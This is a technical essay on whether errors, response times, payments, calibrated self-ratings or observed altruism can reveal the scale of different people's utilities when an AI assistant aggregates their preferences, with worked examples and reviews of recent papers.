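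In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that comparisons between two people's utilities lacked an "outside thing" that both people could measure to show how their units relate. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) take up that phrase and define utilities as comparable when some common unit of this kind exists. They show that Harsanyi's sum, the sum of range-normalized utilities and the product of utilities are all sums of comparable utilities. The product fits because its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. The three rules differ only in the unit. Where several units are possible, Caradonna and Raines hold that choosing among them takes further economic or ethical considerations.

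## Do errors and response times in people's choices reveal the scale?

So far Ann and Bob have always chosen what they like better. Real people sometimes choose the option they like less, and they do so more often when the two are close in value. Someone who much prefers tea to water rarely picks water, but someone who barely prefers tea to coffee often picks coffee. How often people make errors is therefore some evidence of the size of a difference in reward. Response times may be too, because close decisions tend to take longer.

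### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models

Most reward learning systems describe errors with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a person picks option x over option y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(x) − R(y)]))

where β is a positive number called the noise parameter. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as x gets better. A higher β means fewer errors. The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of x divided by the probability of y:

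log-odds = β[R(x) − R(y)]

We can derive the model by assuming that the person adds a random error to the reward of each option and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with a spread proportional to 1/β, we get the model's formula. *The Sign Estimator* models users this way.

The Boltzmann model extends the idea to more options and to behavior over time. In each state, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's long-run value minus the best action's. It is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. In another common model, maximum causal entropy, the person also accounts for her own future randomness when she plans.

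If we double every reward and halve β, all these probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the product βR. The same is true if we multiply R by any positive number and divide β by it. Choices therefore determine the product of the noise parameter and the reward, but not either one separately.

### What a known noise parameter adds

If the assistant somehow knows β, it can learn much more from errors than from perfect choices. Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann policy with a known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution, so the scale is no longer ambiguous. If someone takes tea over coffee 88.1 percent of the time, the log-odds are 2, so her reward for tea is higher by 2/β. If her rewards were twice as large, she would take tea 98.2 percent of the time.

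They proved a stronger result for comparisons between fragments of behavior. If a person makes Bradley–Terry errors with a known β, her comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, including the scale. Error-free comparisons do not determine the scale.

The assistant learns a person's utility scale relative to the noise in her choices. When two options differ in utility by 1/β, she picks the better one 73.1 percent of the time, however much that difference matters to her.

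When an assistant learns from only one person, its designers can set β to 1. Skalse and Abate proved that an assistant that uses the wrong β in the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly, even if the size of the mistake depends on the person's reward function. They also proved that β is the only part of a Boltzmann policy that the assistant can get wrong and still have this guarantee. But when the assistant adds up several people's rewards, a mistake about one person's β changes how much that person counts.

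### Ann and Bob make mistakes

Suppose Ann picks plan A over plan B 88.1 percent of the time, and Bob picks B over A 92.4 percent of the time. The log-odds are 2 for Ann and 2.5 for Bob. If both have the same noise parameter β, Ann's utility is 2/β higher under A and Bob's is 2.5/β higher under B, so B has the higher total utility.

Now suppose that Ann's noise parameter is half of Bob's. Her log-odds of 2 then correspond to a utility difference of 4/β, where β is Bob's noise parameter. Bob's difference is still 2.5/β, so plan A has the higher sum. In general, plan A has the higher sum when Bob's noise parameter is more than 1.25 times Ann's. This is the same threshold as before, because the ratio of Bob's noise parameter to Ann's takes the place of c, the unknown multiplier on Ann's utilities.

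Asking about other plans doesn't help reveal the scale. With the utilities in the original table and a noise parameter of 0.5 for both people, Ann would pick B over E 95.3 percent of the time and A over E 99.3 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of 3 and 5. B is therefore three fifths of the way from E to A for her, which is the same information about the shape of her utilities that her answers about lotteries gave.

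The proof that data can't reveal the scales did not cover people whose errors depend on the stakes, but a small change extends it to the models above. Let κᵢ be person i's noise parameter times her scale. The probability of the data depends only on the κᵢ and everyone's shapes. Once the assistant knows these, further data can't change its beliefs about the scales, so those beliefs come from its assumptions about the noise.

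Some of those assumptions can be tested. Skalse and colleagues caution that the information about sizes depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. If Ann pressed the wrong button 12 percent of the time regardless of the options, the assistant could not infer from her error rate how much she preferred A. But she would then make as many errors choosing between A and E as between A and B, which the assistant could notice.

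The assistant can even detect subtler mistakes, such as assuming the wrong distribution for Ann's errors. If the errors followed a normal distribution instead, the same answers about A and B and about B and E would predict that she picks A over E 99.8 percent of the time, not 99.3 percent. With enough answers, the assistant can tell which distribution fits her better, but no number of answers would show whether her noise parameter equals Bob's.

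### Counting just-noticeable differences

Assuming that everyone has the same noise parameter amounts to counting just-noticeable differences, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. This method uses the smallest difference in value that a person can notice as a unit, and treats that unit as equal for everyone.

The Bradley–Terry model has no sharp line between differences a person notices and differences she misses, so we have to choose one. We call a difference just noticeable, or one step, if she picks the better option 75 percent of the time. The log-odds are then ln 3, or about 1.10, so one step is a difference in reward of 1.10/β. Ann prefers plan A by 1.82 steps and Bob prefers plan B by 2.28, so plan B wins. Requiring 90 percent instead of 75 would double the size of everyone's steps and halve everyone's count, so the choice would stay the same.

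For any person, the number of steps between two options is β times the difference in reward, divided by 1.10. Adding up steps therefore always ranks plans the same way as adding up rewards on the assumption that everyone has the same β.

A defender of this unit can argue that a person can hardly care about a difference too small to affect anything she does. The point at which differences start to matter would then be the natural place to match one person with another.

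But training can increase the number of steps. Someone who takes a wine-tasting course may learn to tell apart bottles that used to seem the same to her. There are now more steps between a cheap bottle and a good one, so an assistant that counts steps gives more weight to her wishes about wine. A defender of counting steps may accept this and say that wine now matters more to her. That is plausible if she enjoys the good bottle more than she used to, but less so if the course only taught her to recognize it.

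### Do consistent choosers have more at stake?

People can be more or less consistent for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Suppose Ann answers the assistant's questions on her phone while she looks after a child, and this halves her noise parameter. Her log-odds fall from 2 to 1, and she picks plan A only 73.1 percent of the time. An assistant that assumes equal noise gives her half as much weight as before, although the plans' value to her hasn't changed. Fatigue, haste, unfamiliar options or questions in a second language could have the same effect.

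This ambiguity affects *The Sign Estimator*'s criticism of the standard way of training reward models, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. The paper proves that, when the differences between the options' features follow a normal distribution, the result is a weighted average of users' preferences. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is her probability of picking a given option, so people who choose consistently count for less. The paper objects that these people "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". But someone can be well informed about a choice without caring much about it, and the objection is strongest if consistent people really do care more.

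Treating consistent choices as a sign of strong preference also rewards people for appearing consistent. Bob can answer B every time, whatever he feels in the moment. If he picks B 99 percent of the time, his log-odds are 4.6, and at 99.9 percent they are 6.9. Nine fewer errors in a thousand answers thus raise his weight by half. If he always picks B, the best-fitting utility difference is infinite.

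Defenders of equal noise can rightly reply that, in a large group, their assumption still leads to the right choice if people's noise parameters are unrelated to what they want. Let vᵢ be the true difference between A and B for person i, and βᵢ her noise parameter. The assistant can estimate each person's βᵢvᵢ and take the average. If the noise parameters are unrelated to the differences, this average is the average noise parameter times the average difference. It has the same sign as the average difference, so the assistant chooses the right plan even though it is wrong about almost everyone individually. The assistant can still choose the wrong plan if people who want one thing answer more consistently than people who want another.

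Differences in how noisily people choose may not average out across a group, because they can be correlated with what people prefer. Suppose half of a group prefers A by 5 units of utility and the other half prefers B by 4, so A has the higher total. If A's supporters answer in a second language and have a noise parameter of 0.3, while B's supporters have one of 0.5, the log-odds of their choices are 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for A and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for B. An assistant that treats these log-odds as utilities then chooses B. In a group of two, such as Ann and Bob, there are too few people for the differences to average out.

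People may well pay more attention, and so choose more consistently, when they have more at stake, but this doesn't yield the right weights. If a person's noise parameter rose in proportion to her scale, her log-odds would rise with the square of the scale, so someone with twice as much at stake would count four times as much.

The assistant also can't easily measure each person's noise separately. To compare Ann's β with Bob's, it would need a choice in which the difference between the options is worth the same to both, and finding one requires the comparison of utilities it is trying to make. It could ask them which of two lines is longer, since the difference in length is the same for everyone, but this would measure errors in perception rather than in judging what they want.

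### Response times and the drift-diffusion model

Response times can distinguish some cases that choices alone can't. If Ann often picks the worse plan, she may have little at stake, or she may have decided hastily. We would expect her to take longer if she has little at stake.

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists and neuroscientists use widely, makes this precise. A person choosing between x and y gathers evidence, which starts at zero and moves up or down over time:

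W(t) = vt + B(t)

The drift v is the difference in utility between x and y, and B(t) is Brownian motion, a random path whose variance after t seconds is t. The person picks x when the evidence reaches a threshold b, and picks y when it reaches −b. A more careful person has a higher threshold, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes.

The probability that she picks x is 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with a noise parameter of 2b, so if we only see choices, we learn only the product bv. The average time is

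average time = (b/v) tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as bv grows. To see why, note that the evidence ends at b or −b, and that its average final value is b tanh(bv). Since it moves by v per second on average, we divide by v to get the time.

Ann's log-odds of 2 mean that bv = 1. Her drift is 0.5 if her threshold is 2, and 1 if her threshold is 1. She makes the same choices either way, so her choices couldn't distinguish the two cases, but her average response time is 3.05 seconds with the higher threshold and 0.76 seconds with the lower one. If Bob has a threshold of 2, his log-odds of 2.5 give him a drift of 0.625 and an average time of 2.71 seconds. If Ann takes 3.05 seconds, Bob's drift is larger and plan B wins. If she takes 0.76 seconds, her noise parameter is half of Bob's, her drift is larger and plan A wins.

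Response times include time spent reading the question, which can change the result. If Ann spends 1.5 of her 3.05 seconds reading, and Bob reads the question at a glance, she spends only 1.55 seconds deciding. Her drift is then about 0.70, which is more than Bob's, so A wins.

### Learning from people who answer only once

An assistant can work out Ann's threshold if it watches her make many choices, but companies that train language models often have only a few answers from each of many anonymous people. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that response times can help even if each person answers a single question. They assume that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same unknown threshold, but that people's drifts differ. They aim to find the average drift, which they treat as the average difference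 in utility.

Choices alone can make an option look good when it is bad on average. In an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70 percent of people slightly prefer an option, giving it a utility of 1 against 0 for the alternative, and the other 30 percent strongly oppose it, giving it a utility of −M. If M is 10, the option's average utility is −2.3. But people pick it about 51 percent of the time, so a single Bradley–Terry model gives it a positive reward. The model can't detect how strong the minority's opposition is, because each opponent gives only one answer. In the drift-diffusion model, though, opponents would answer in about a fifth of the time supporters take.

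Echenique and colleagues use this by giving each choice a weight that depends on its response time t. Let z be 1 if a person picks x and −1 if she picks y. They find a weight w(t), which also depends on the threshold b, that makes the average of z × w(t) approach the average drift as the number of people grows. Their first theorem shows that this works for any distribution of drifts, and that no other smooth weight function does.

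With a threshold of 2, the formula gives a choice made after half a second a weight of 3.5. The weight falls to 1.5 after one second, 0.20 after three seconds and about 0.01 after six. Quick choices get much more weight because they are more likely to come from people with strong preferences.

The method still needs the threshold, which the second and third theorems show how to estimate from the fastest answers. To answer almost at once, a person's evidence has to reach the threshold through a rare run of luck, and how rare this is depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. Her drift has little time to matter. For a person with drift v, the average of exp(−λt) over her response times t is

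cosh(bv) / cosh(b√(2λ + v²))

where cosh is a function that grows roughly exponentially for large inputs. A large λ makes slow answers count for almost nothing. If we take the negative logarithm and divide by √(2λ), the result approaches b as λ grows, whatever v is. The same holds for a mixture of people with different drifts, provided the drifts are not too extreme. Comparing the result at λ and 4λ removes most of the remaining error.

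The fourth theorem shows that one can use the estimated threshold in the weights and still recover the average drift with enough data. The fifth theorem covers many options described by the same list of features. Each person weights the features differently, and the method recovers the average of these weights by ordinary regression. The paper also accounts for reading time, but only if it is the same for everyone.

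In simulations with up to ten million answers, the new method's error kept falling as the data grew. The error of a method that used only choices leveled off, even though Echenique and colleagues gave it the true threshold. The simulated people were built to follow the drift-diffusion model, so the simulations test the mathematics, not whether real people behave that way.

### Money now or later

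The paper also uses data on real people from an earlier experiment. Participants chose between a smaller sum today, from 50 cents to $9.50, and $10 after a delay of one day to one year. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices from 98 participants and described each choice by two features, the difference in money and the delay. They then tried to recover the participants' average weights on these features from a sample of the choices, without knowing who had made each one.

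As a baseline, they fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and averaged the results. They compared only the direction of the average weights, which shows how money trades off against delay. This choice-only method leveled off at a cosine similarity of about 0.993 to 0.994, or an angle of about 6.5 degrees. With 5,000 choices, the new method reached about 0.998, or 3.6 degrees.

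This is some evidence that response times help recover an average trade-off from anonymous data. It can't show that the method weights each participant correctly, because the standard of comparison is an average of Bradley–Terry models fitted separately to each person, which already assumes a weighting. It treats everyone's noise parameter as equal, so participants who chose more consistently count for more.

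Some participants' choices may fit a pair of weights without error, which makes the best-fitting weights infinite. To prevent this, Echenique and colleagues added a penalty of strength 0.1 on large weights. How much a perfectly consistent participant counts in the average then depends on the penalty. Echenique and colleagues say the experiment is not a claim about identification, since people follow the drift-diffusion model only approximately.

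### When people differ in how careful they are

The shared threshold is a strong assumption, because some people are more careful than others. In an appendix, Echenique and colleagues show that the assistant can't learn people's thresholds if each person gives only one answer and there are no limits on how thresholds vary. As the data grow, the estimated threshold approaches the lowest in the group, since the fastest answers come mostly from the least careful people.

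The assistant then gives careful people too little weight and mistakes their strong preferences for very weak ones. Suppose most people have a threshold of 2, but some have a threshold of 1. The estimate approaches 1, which gives a choice made after one second a weight of about 0.15 instead of 1.5, and a choice made after three seconds a weight of about 0.0001 instead of 0.20.

The appendix concludes that the method remains roughly accurate if thresholds vary little. If they vary more, it suggests grouping people by something observable, such as the task or the kind of annotator, and estimating one threshold per group. This works if people within a group have similar thresholds. With repeated answers from each person, as with Ann and Bob, the assistant can do better by estimating each person's threshold separately.

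### The noise still sets the unit

Even then, the model has one more quantity that can differ between people. The Brownian motion in the formula has a variance of t after t seconds for everyone. To let the amount of noise vary, we write

W(t) = vt + sB(t)

where s is the person's noise level. Now multiply v, b and s by the same positive number k. At every moment, the evidence is k times what it was, and so is the threshold. The person therefore reaches the threshold at exactly the same moment and makes the same choice. This is true of every single decision, so no data on choices and times can tell k = 1 from any other value. The data determine v/s and b/s, but not v, b or s.

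The table shows what this means for Ann and Bob. Throughout, Bob has a noise level of 1, a threshold of 2 and a drift of 0.625, and Ann picks A over B 88.1 percent of the time.

| Ann's average time | Her noise level | Her threshold | Her drift | Plan with the higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05 s | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.76 s | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | A |
| 3.05 s | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 | A |

An average time of 3.05 seconds fits both a noise level of 1, which favors B, and a noise level of 1.5, which favors A. Given that average time, A wins whenever Ann's noise level is more than 1.25 times Bob's. Response times have removed the uncertainty about how careful each person is, but the choice between A and B now depends on the ratio of the noise levels, as it previously depended on the ratio of the noise parameters.

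Echenique and colleagues discuss the shared threshold at length, but they assume the shared noise level when they define the model. They say that response times determine both the threshold and the scale of utility, which is correct if everyone's noise level is 1. They also present response times as the measure of intensity that makes utilities comparable, and therefore as a way around Arrow's theorem. In their model, comparing people's utilities depends on treating a given amount of noise as equal for everyone.

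On one interpretation in the paper, the evidence consists of noisy signals about how good each option is, and the person stops when waiting longer is no longer worthwhile. Someone who knows the options well would then get clearer signals. She would decide faster and more accurately than a newcomer with as much at stake, and an assistant that assumes equal noise would give her more weight. The objection to equal noise parameters therefore still applies, although the assistant no longer mistakes haste for indifference.

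Measuring the noise in people's brains wouldn't reveal the scale either. In the model, drift equals the difference in utility between the options, but one person's drift might be twice that difference and another's half. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her drift per unit of utility by ten doesn't change her behavior, drift or noise level. To compare people's utilities, the assistant would still need to know how much drift a unit of utility produces in each person.

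### Where recent methods get the scale

Methods for learning from people with different preferences usually set the scale in the same way, often without presenting this as a comparison between people. *The Sign Estimator* gives every user's random errors the same spread and sets the utility of one reference option to 0 for everyone. It also assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Under these assumptions, people pick the option with the higher average utility in any pair more than half of the time, so the method fits a reward function that agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible.

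If the assistant asks Ann and Bob equally often, they pick plan A in 47.8 percent of all answers, so the method chooses B. The answers would be the same if Ann's noise parameter were half of Bob's and A had the higher sum of utilities, so the method would still choose B.

The paper's main experiment has the same feature. In it, the language model GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely each of 200 synthetic personas, based on interviews with real people, is to prefer one answer over another. The experiment then fits a list of weights to each persona's probabilities and treats the average of the 200 lists as the truth. Measured against that average, the new method reduced the angular error from 63 to 41 degrees. But a persona's weights are large when GPT-4o-mini gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. Such probabilities may mean the person cares a great deal, or only that her interview makes her easy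 to predict.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to infer a new person's preferences from a few of her choices. They give each person her own reward function but assume everyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a noise parameter of 1. They prove that their network can fail to predict a new person's choice probabilities from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and report that adding response times solves the problem.

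The failure comes from the network's linear form, not from the confusion of noise and scale. Suppose there is one feature, and a person's weight on it is θ. The network averages her choices, counting 1 for one option and −1 for the other, and multiplies the average by a fixed number. The average is tanh(θ/2), which levels off as θ grows, so the network underestimates strong preferences. If the fixed number gives the right answer for θ = 1, the network infers about 1.6 when θ = 2 and about 2.1 when θ = 4.

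Someone who knew that the noise parameter was 1 could invert the curve and recover θ from choices. Sun and colleagues describe the limit as fundamental even for expressive transformers, but their proof covers a network with a single simplified layer. Neither their theorem nor the response times provide evidence about whether everyone's noise parameter is 1.

Other papers bound people's utilities. For example, the main theorems of Echenique and colleagues require that nobody's drift exceed some number M. This keeps extreme cases from distorting the estimates, but it does not determine the scale, and neither do the common bounds on rewards in assistance games with several people.

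A designer can also avoid adding different people's utilities together. *The Sign Estimator* mentions personalized methods, including variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024. If a system learns Ann's preferences only to answer Ann, the scale of her reward function does no harm. But the scale matters again if someone later averages Ann's and Bob's models to choose one plan for both. With both noise parameters set to 1, Ann's model favors A by 2 and Bob's favors B by 2.5, so the average favors B.

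## Do payments, self-ratings or sacrifices for others reveal the scale?

Errors and response times show how large a difference in utility is relative to the noise in one person's decisions. To compare Ann's utilities with Bob's, the assistant needs something it can measure both against. It could try money, since both of them can spend it. It could also ask them to rate their own satisfaction, or watch what each gives up for the other.

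### What a payment measures

Let u(x, m) be a person's utility when she gets option x and has m dollars to spend on other things. Her willingness to pay for plan A over plan B is the largest sum p that she would give up to get A, so it satisfies

u(A, m − p) = u(B, m).

If p is small, giving it up costs her about p × μ in utility, where μ is her marginal utility of money, the utility of one more dollar. Therefore

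p ≈ [u(A, m) − u(B, m)] / μ.

If we multiply all of a person's utilities by ten, the difference in utility between two plans becomes ten times larger. But μ, the utility she gets from an extra dollar, also becomes ten times larger, so p, the amount she would pay to get the plan she prefers, stays the same. Payments, like her other choices, therefore don't reveal the scale of her utilities. To turn payments into comparable utilities, the assistant has to assume something about how much utility each person gets from a dollar.

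Suppose Ann would pay up to $40 to get plan A instead of plan B, and Bob would pay up to $40 to get B instead of A. Ann has $1,000 to spend this month and Bob has $10,000. If a dollar is worth the same to both, the plans tie. But most people would guess that losing $40 is a bigger sacrifice for Ann. A common model sets the utility of having m dollars to spend at k ln m, where k is positive, so an extra dollar is worth about k/m. The difference in utility between the plans is then k ln(1,000/960), or 0.041k, for Ann and k ln(10,000/9,960), or 0.004k, for Bob. If k is the same for both, Ann's preference is about ten times as strong as Bob's, and A wins.

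The assistant can test part of this model. Someone whose utility of money is logarithmic is indifferent between keeping $1,000 and taking an even chance of ending up with $500 or $2,000, so Ann's answers about such gambles would show whether the shape is right. They wouldn't show her k, which only sets the scale of her utility. Still, Bob's preference is stronger only if his k is more than ten times Ann's, so someone who is sure that people don't differ that much can choose A without knowing the exact ratio. If Bob had $1,100 to spend instead of $10,000, a k about 10 percent higher than Ann's would be enough to reverse the choice.

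When a lot is at stake, the sum a person names also depends on whether the assistant asks what they would pay or what they would accept. Suppose Ann and Bob each have $1,000 and the same k. Ann prefers plan A by a utility difference of exactly k, and Bob prefers plan B by the same amount. Ann would pay at most $632 to get A. If Bob already had a right to B, he would demand at least $1,718 to give it up. An assistant that compared these two sums would choose B, even though the utility differences are equal.

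### Why one person's 7 is another person's 8

The assistant could instead ask Ann and Bob how satisfied they are on a scale from 0 to 10. If both answer 7, they still may not be equally satisfied, because Ann may reserve 10 for the best day of her life while Bob gives a 10 to any good day. Some people also avoid the ends of a scale.

Researchers who study survey answers call this scale-use heterogeneity. One remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of a made-up person whose well-being everyone in the survey rates. If Bob rates every vignette 2 points higher than Ann does, the researcher concludes that Bob uses higher numbers in general, and lowers his rating of his own life to correct for this. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports an objection that the economist Angus Deaton raised in 2011. People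 may differ in how much they empathize with the person in the vignette, and they may fill in missing details from their own lives. They would then be rating different situations.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore added questions about things that everyone can see. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how dark a gray circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on the map of an invented continent. The researchers call these calibration questions, a term that also covers vignettes. In the main sample, 3,358 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform MTurk, answered 18 calibration questions and 33 questions about their well-being.

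The model describes each person's use of the slider by two numbers. A shift moves all her ratings up or down, and a stretch spreads them out or pulls them together around a center, which the data put at about 60:

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (common rating − 60)

A person's common rating is the average rating respondents would give if they were all in her situation. Suppose Ann has a shift of 5 and a stretch of 1.5, Bob has a shift of −5 and a stretch of 0.5, and both rate their lives at 70. Ann's 70 corresponds to a common rating of about 63, and Bob's to 90. Differences of this size are not unusual. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that shifts have a standard deviation of about 8 points and that 95 percent of stretches lie between 0.4 and 1.6.

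### What calibration achieves

People who gave higher ratings to circles, lines and regions also rated their own lives slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for vignettes, but some of that may come from people reading their own situation into them. The paper estimates that about three fifths of the variation in how people use the scale appears regardless of what the question is about.

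Calibration seems to remove much of the difference in how people use numbers. The best evidence comes from comparing people's ratings with their answers in physical units. Respondents rated their height from 0 to 100 and also gave it in feet and inches. With both measures standardized, the coefficient linking them rose from 0.49 before calibration to 0.85 after it, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

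Differences in scale use often matter little for research on large groups. Adjusting for them barely changed how life satisfaction varied with income, age or marriage, although it changed several results about anxiety. An assistant that serves Ann and Bob has a harder task, because it needs to know how each of them uses the scale. Even with 18 calibration questions, the estimate of one person's stretch had an average standard error of 0.27. If the assistant estimates Ann's stretch at 1 and is off by up to one standard error, the correct multiplier for the differences between her ratings could be anything from 0.79 to 1.37. That range includes 1.25, where the choice switches from B to A. Because individual estimates are so imprecise, Benjamin and colleagues advise against adjusting individual scores and instead estimate averages and variances for groups. Their estimates may change, because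 they plan to revise the paper, according to the Unjournal's published evaluation of it, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025).

More calibration questions would reduce the error. They wouldn't help with the assumptions, of which the paper makes four:

- One person's use of the scale is a straight-line function of another's.
- Everyone perceives the situation in a calibration question alike.
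- People use the scale for their well-being as they do, on average, for calibration questions with similar ratings.
- Errors in people's answers are independent of one another and of what the survey is trying to measure.

Comparing utilities depends mostly on the third assumption. Suppose that Ann's feelings are twice as intense as Bob's, from the worst to the best. The slider's ends are labeled "Lowest level possible" and "Highest level possible", and Ann and Bob may each take these to mean the extremes they can imagine for themselves. They then give the same rating to days that fall at the same point in their own ranges. They also give the same number to the same gray circle. The assistant finds no difference in how they use the scale and concludes that a point on the slider represents the same amount of utility for both, when it represents twice as much for Ann.

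Vignettes can also hide the difference when people imagine the same situation but would be affected by it differently. Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents to imagine their own lives with a few details changed, such as how well they remember things. If Ann would suffer more than Bob from the same poor memory, she gives it a lower rating. The method treats the situation as identical for both, so it corrects her lower rating as a difference in how she uses the scale, which removes the kind of difference the assistant is meant to find.

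Benjamin and colleagues don't claim to measure utility. They avoid calling the adjusted ratings true well-being because they think this would require further philosophical assumptions. In his comments on the paper, Caspar Kaiser (2026) lists a separate open problem, which is whether the quantity behind people's ratings equals their utility. He also asks whether the results hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys, and whether ratings rise linearly with what they measure.

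Adding up self-ratings depends heavily on a straight-line relationship between the ratings and what they measure. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025) found experimentally that people depart from this relationship only mildly, and then recalculated more than 30,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Mild departures almost never changed the direction of an effect, but they made the relative sizes of effects unreliable. Judging whether Ann's preference for A outweighs Bob's for B requires relative sizes, while judging whether A or B is better for Ann requires only the direction.

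People could also learn to exploit calibration. If Bob deliberately rates all the circles close to 60, the assistant infers that he has a small stretch and magnifies the differences between his other ratings. With an estimated stretch of 0.5, it counts a gap of 20 points between two plans as 40. The method works best when respondents have nothing to gain from their answers, as in an anonymous survey, but they do have something to gain when an assistant is about to choose between A and B.

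### Watching people help each other

When Ann gives up an hour of her evening to save Bob two, she seems to make the comparison herself. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask whether an observer can use such sacrifices to learn both what people want for themselves and how much they care about others. In their model, agent i has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which is what it wants for itself, and an altruism level λᵢ. In a group, it acts to maximize the effective reward

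Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other members' intrinsic rewards).

An agent with altruism level λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own. Negative values describe agents that want others to do badly. The model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each agent has the same altruism level toward everyone.

The agents make Boltzmann errors, and each takes the others' behavior into account. This leads to a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a noisy best response to the others' policies. Villin and Dimitrakakis give all agents the same noise parameter and assume for their theorem that the observer knows it.

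Watching one group isn't enough, even if the observer knows everyone's altruism level, because potential shaping changes the agents' rewards without changing their behavior. A second group helps because an agent's new partners act differently, so the same action leads to different states. A shaping term that had no effect on the agent's behavior in the first group would then change it in the second.

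The main theorem covers n + 1 agents that play in groups of n. Suppose the observer sees each agent in two groups, and the partners behave differently enough in the two that a certain matrix of transition probabilities has the highest possible rank. The observer can then determine every agent's altruism level exactly, and every intrinsic reward function up to a constant. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) explain in the published version that three groups can be enough. When three agents play two at a time, these are the three possible pairs.

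To prove this, Villin and Dimitrakakis suppose that the observer has an agent's altruism level wrong and ask which other error could hide this one. An error in the agent's long-run values can't, because with two suitable groups those values can shift only by a constant. An error in the agent's own reward function can't either, because the correction would have to differ between the groups. Only an error in the others' rewards remains possible. If the observer doubles its estimate of Ann's altruism and halves its estimate of Bob's rewards, it predicts the same behavior for Ann. But with smaller rewards at stake for Bob and a fixed noise parameter, it predicts that he will make more errors than he does.

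### Random games and a kitchen

The experiments use simulated agents to compare several ways of estimating altruism and rewards. The most accurate method estimates each agent's policy, then searches for rewards under which those policies would be close to noisy best responses. A slower method calculates the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how well that equilibrium predicts the data.

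In one set of random games with 512 states, three agents from a pool of four played at a time. Each agent had an altruism level between −5 and 5, and received a reward of 1 for some randomly chosen combinations of state and action and 0 for the rest. In a second experiment, based on the video game *Overcooked*, three chefs took turns working in pairs. One wanted to deliver soup, one to cook it, and one to do both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0.

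The table gives the errors in the estimates, on a scale where random guessing would score 1. The total amount of data was the same whether there was one group or several.

| Experiment | Method | Estimate | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | Policies first | Altruism | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Random games | Equilibrium | Altruism | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Kitchen | Policies first | Altruism | 0.008 | 0.076 |
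| Kitchen | Policies first | Intrinsic rewards | 0.016 | 0.225 |

Using several groups helped most with the method that estimates policies first. Its error in the random games' intrinsic rewards also fell to about a seventh. In these three-player games, the equilibrium method did nearly as well with a single group, possibly because its built-in assumptions, such as a common range for everyone's rewards, supplied some of the information a second group would have added. It was much less reliable with four players.

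Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one of the chefs with an AI partner that used the estimated rewards and an altruism level they chose. When the rewards were learned from several groups, raising the altruism level made the remaining chef better off, by almost the same amount as if the partner had known the true rewards. An older method, which learned from one group, did not separate the chefs' own wishes from their spite. Raising the altruism level of a partner that used its estimates did not help the other chef and sometimes made them worse off. So an assistant that watches people who dislike each other has good reason to separate what they want for themselves from what they want for others.

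These experiments don't test whether the method can recover differences in scale, because all the agents had the same noise parameter and intrinsic rewards that ran from 0 to 1, and the estimation procedure kept its estimates within that range.

### Two accounts of the same sacrifices

Suppose we drop two of the model's assumptions. Each agent now has its own noise parameter, and agent i can care about different agents k to different degrees λᵢₖ. Its effective reward is

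Rᵢ = rᵢ + Σ λᵢₖrₖ,

where the sum runs over the other members of the group. Now multiply each agent's intrinsic reward by its own positive number, so that rₖ becomes cₖrₖ, and replace λᵢₖ by λᵢₖcᵢ/cₖ. The new effective reward is

cᵢrᵢ + Σ λᵢₖ(cᵢ/cₖ)cₖrₖ = cᵢ(rᵢ + Σ λᵢₖrₖ) = cᵢRᵢ.

Every agent's effective reward has only been multiplied by a positive number. If we also divide agent i's noise parameter by cᵢ, its action probabilities stay the same in every group and environment. We therefore cannot infer the cᵢ, however many groups we observe.

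For example, Ann gains 4 if the assistant chooses A over B, and Bob loses 5. Each cares a little about the other.

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own gain from A | 4 | 8 |
| Bob's own gain from B | 5 | 5 |
| Ann's weight on Bob | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bob's weight on Ann | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ann's effective preference for A | 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 | 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 6 |
| Bob's effective preference for B | 5 − 0.25 × 4 = 4 | 5 − 0.125 × 8 = 4 |
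| Ann's noise parameter | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bob's noise parameter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan with the higher sum of own gains | B | A |

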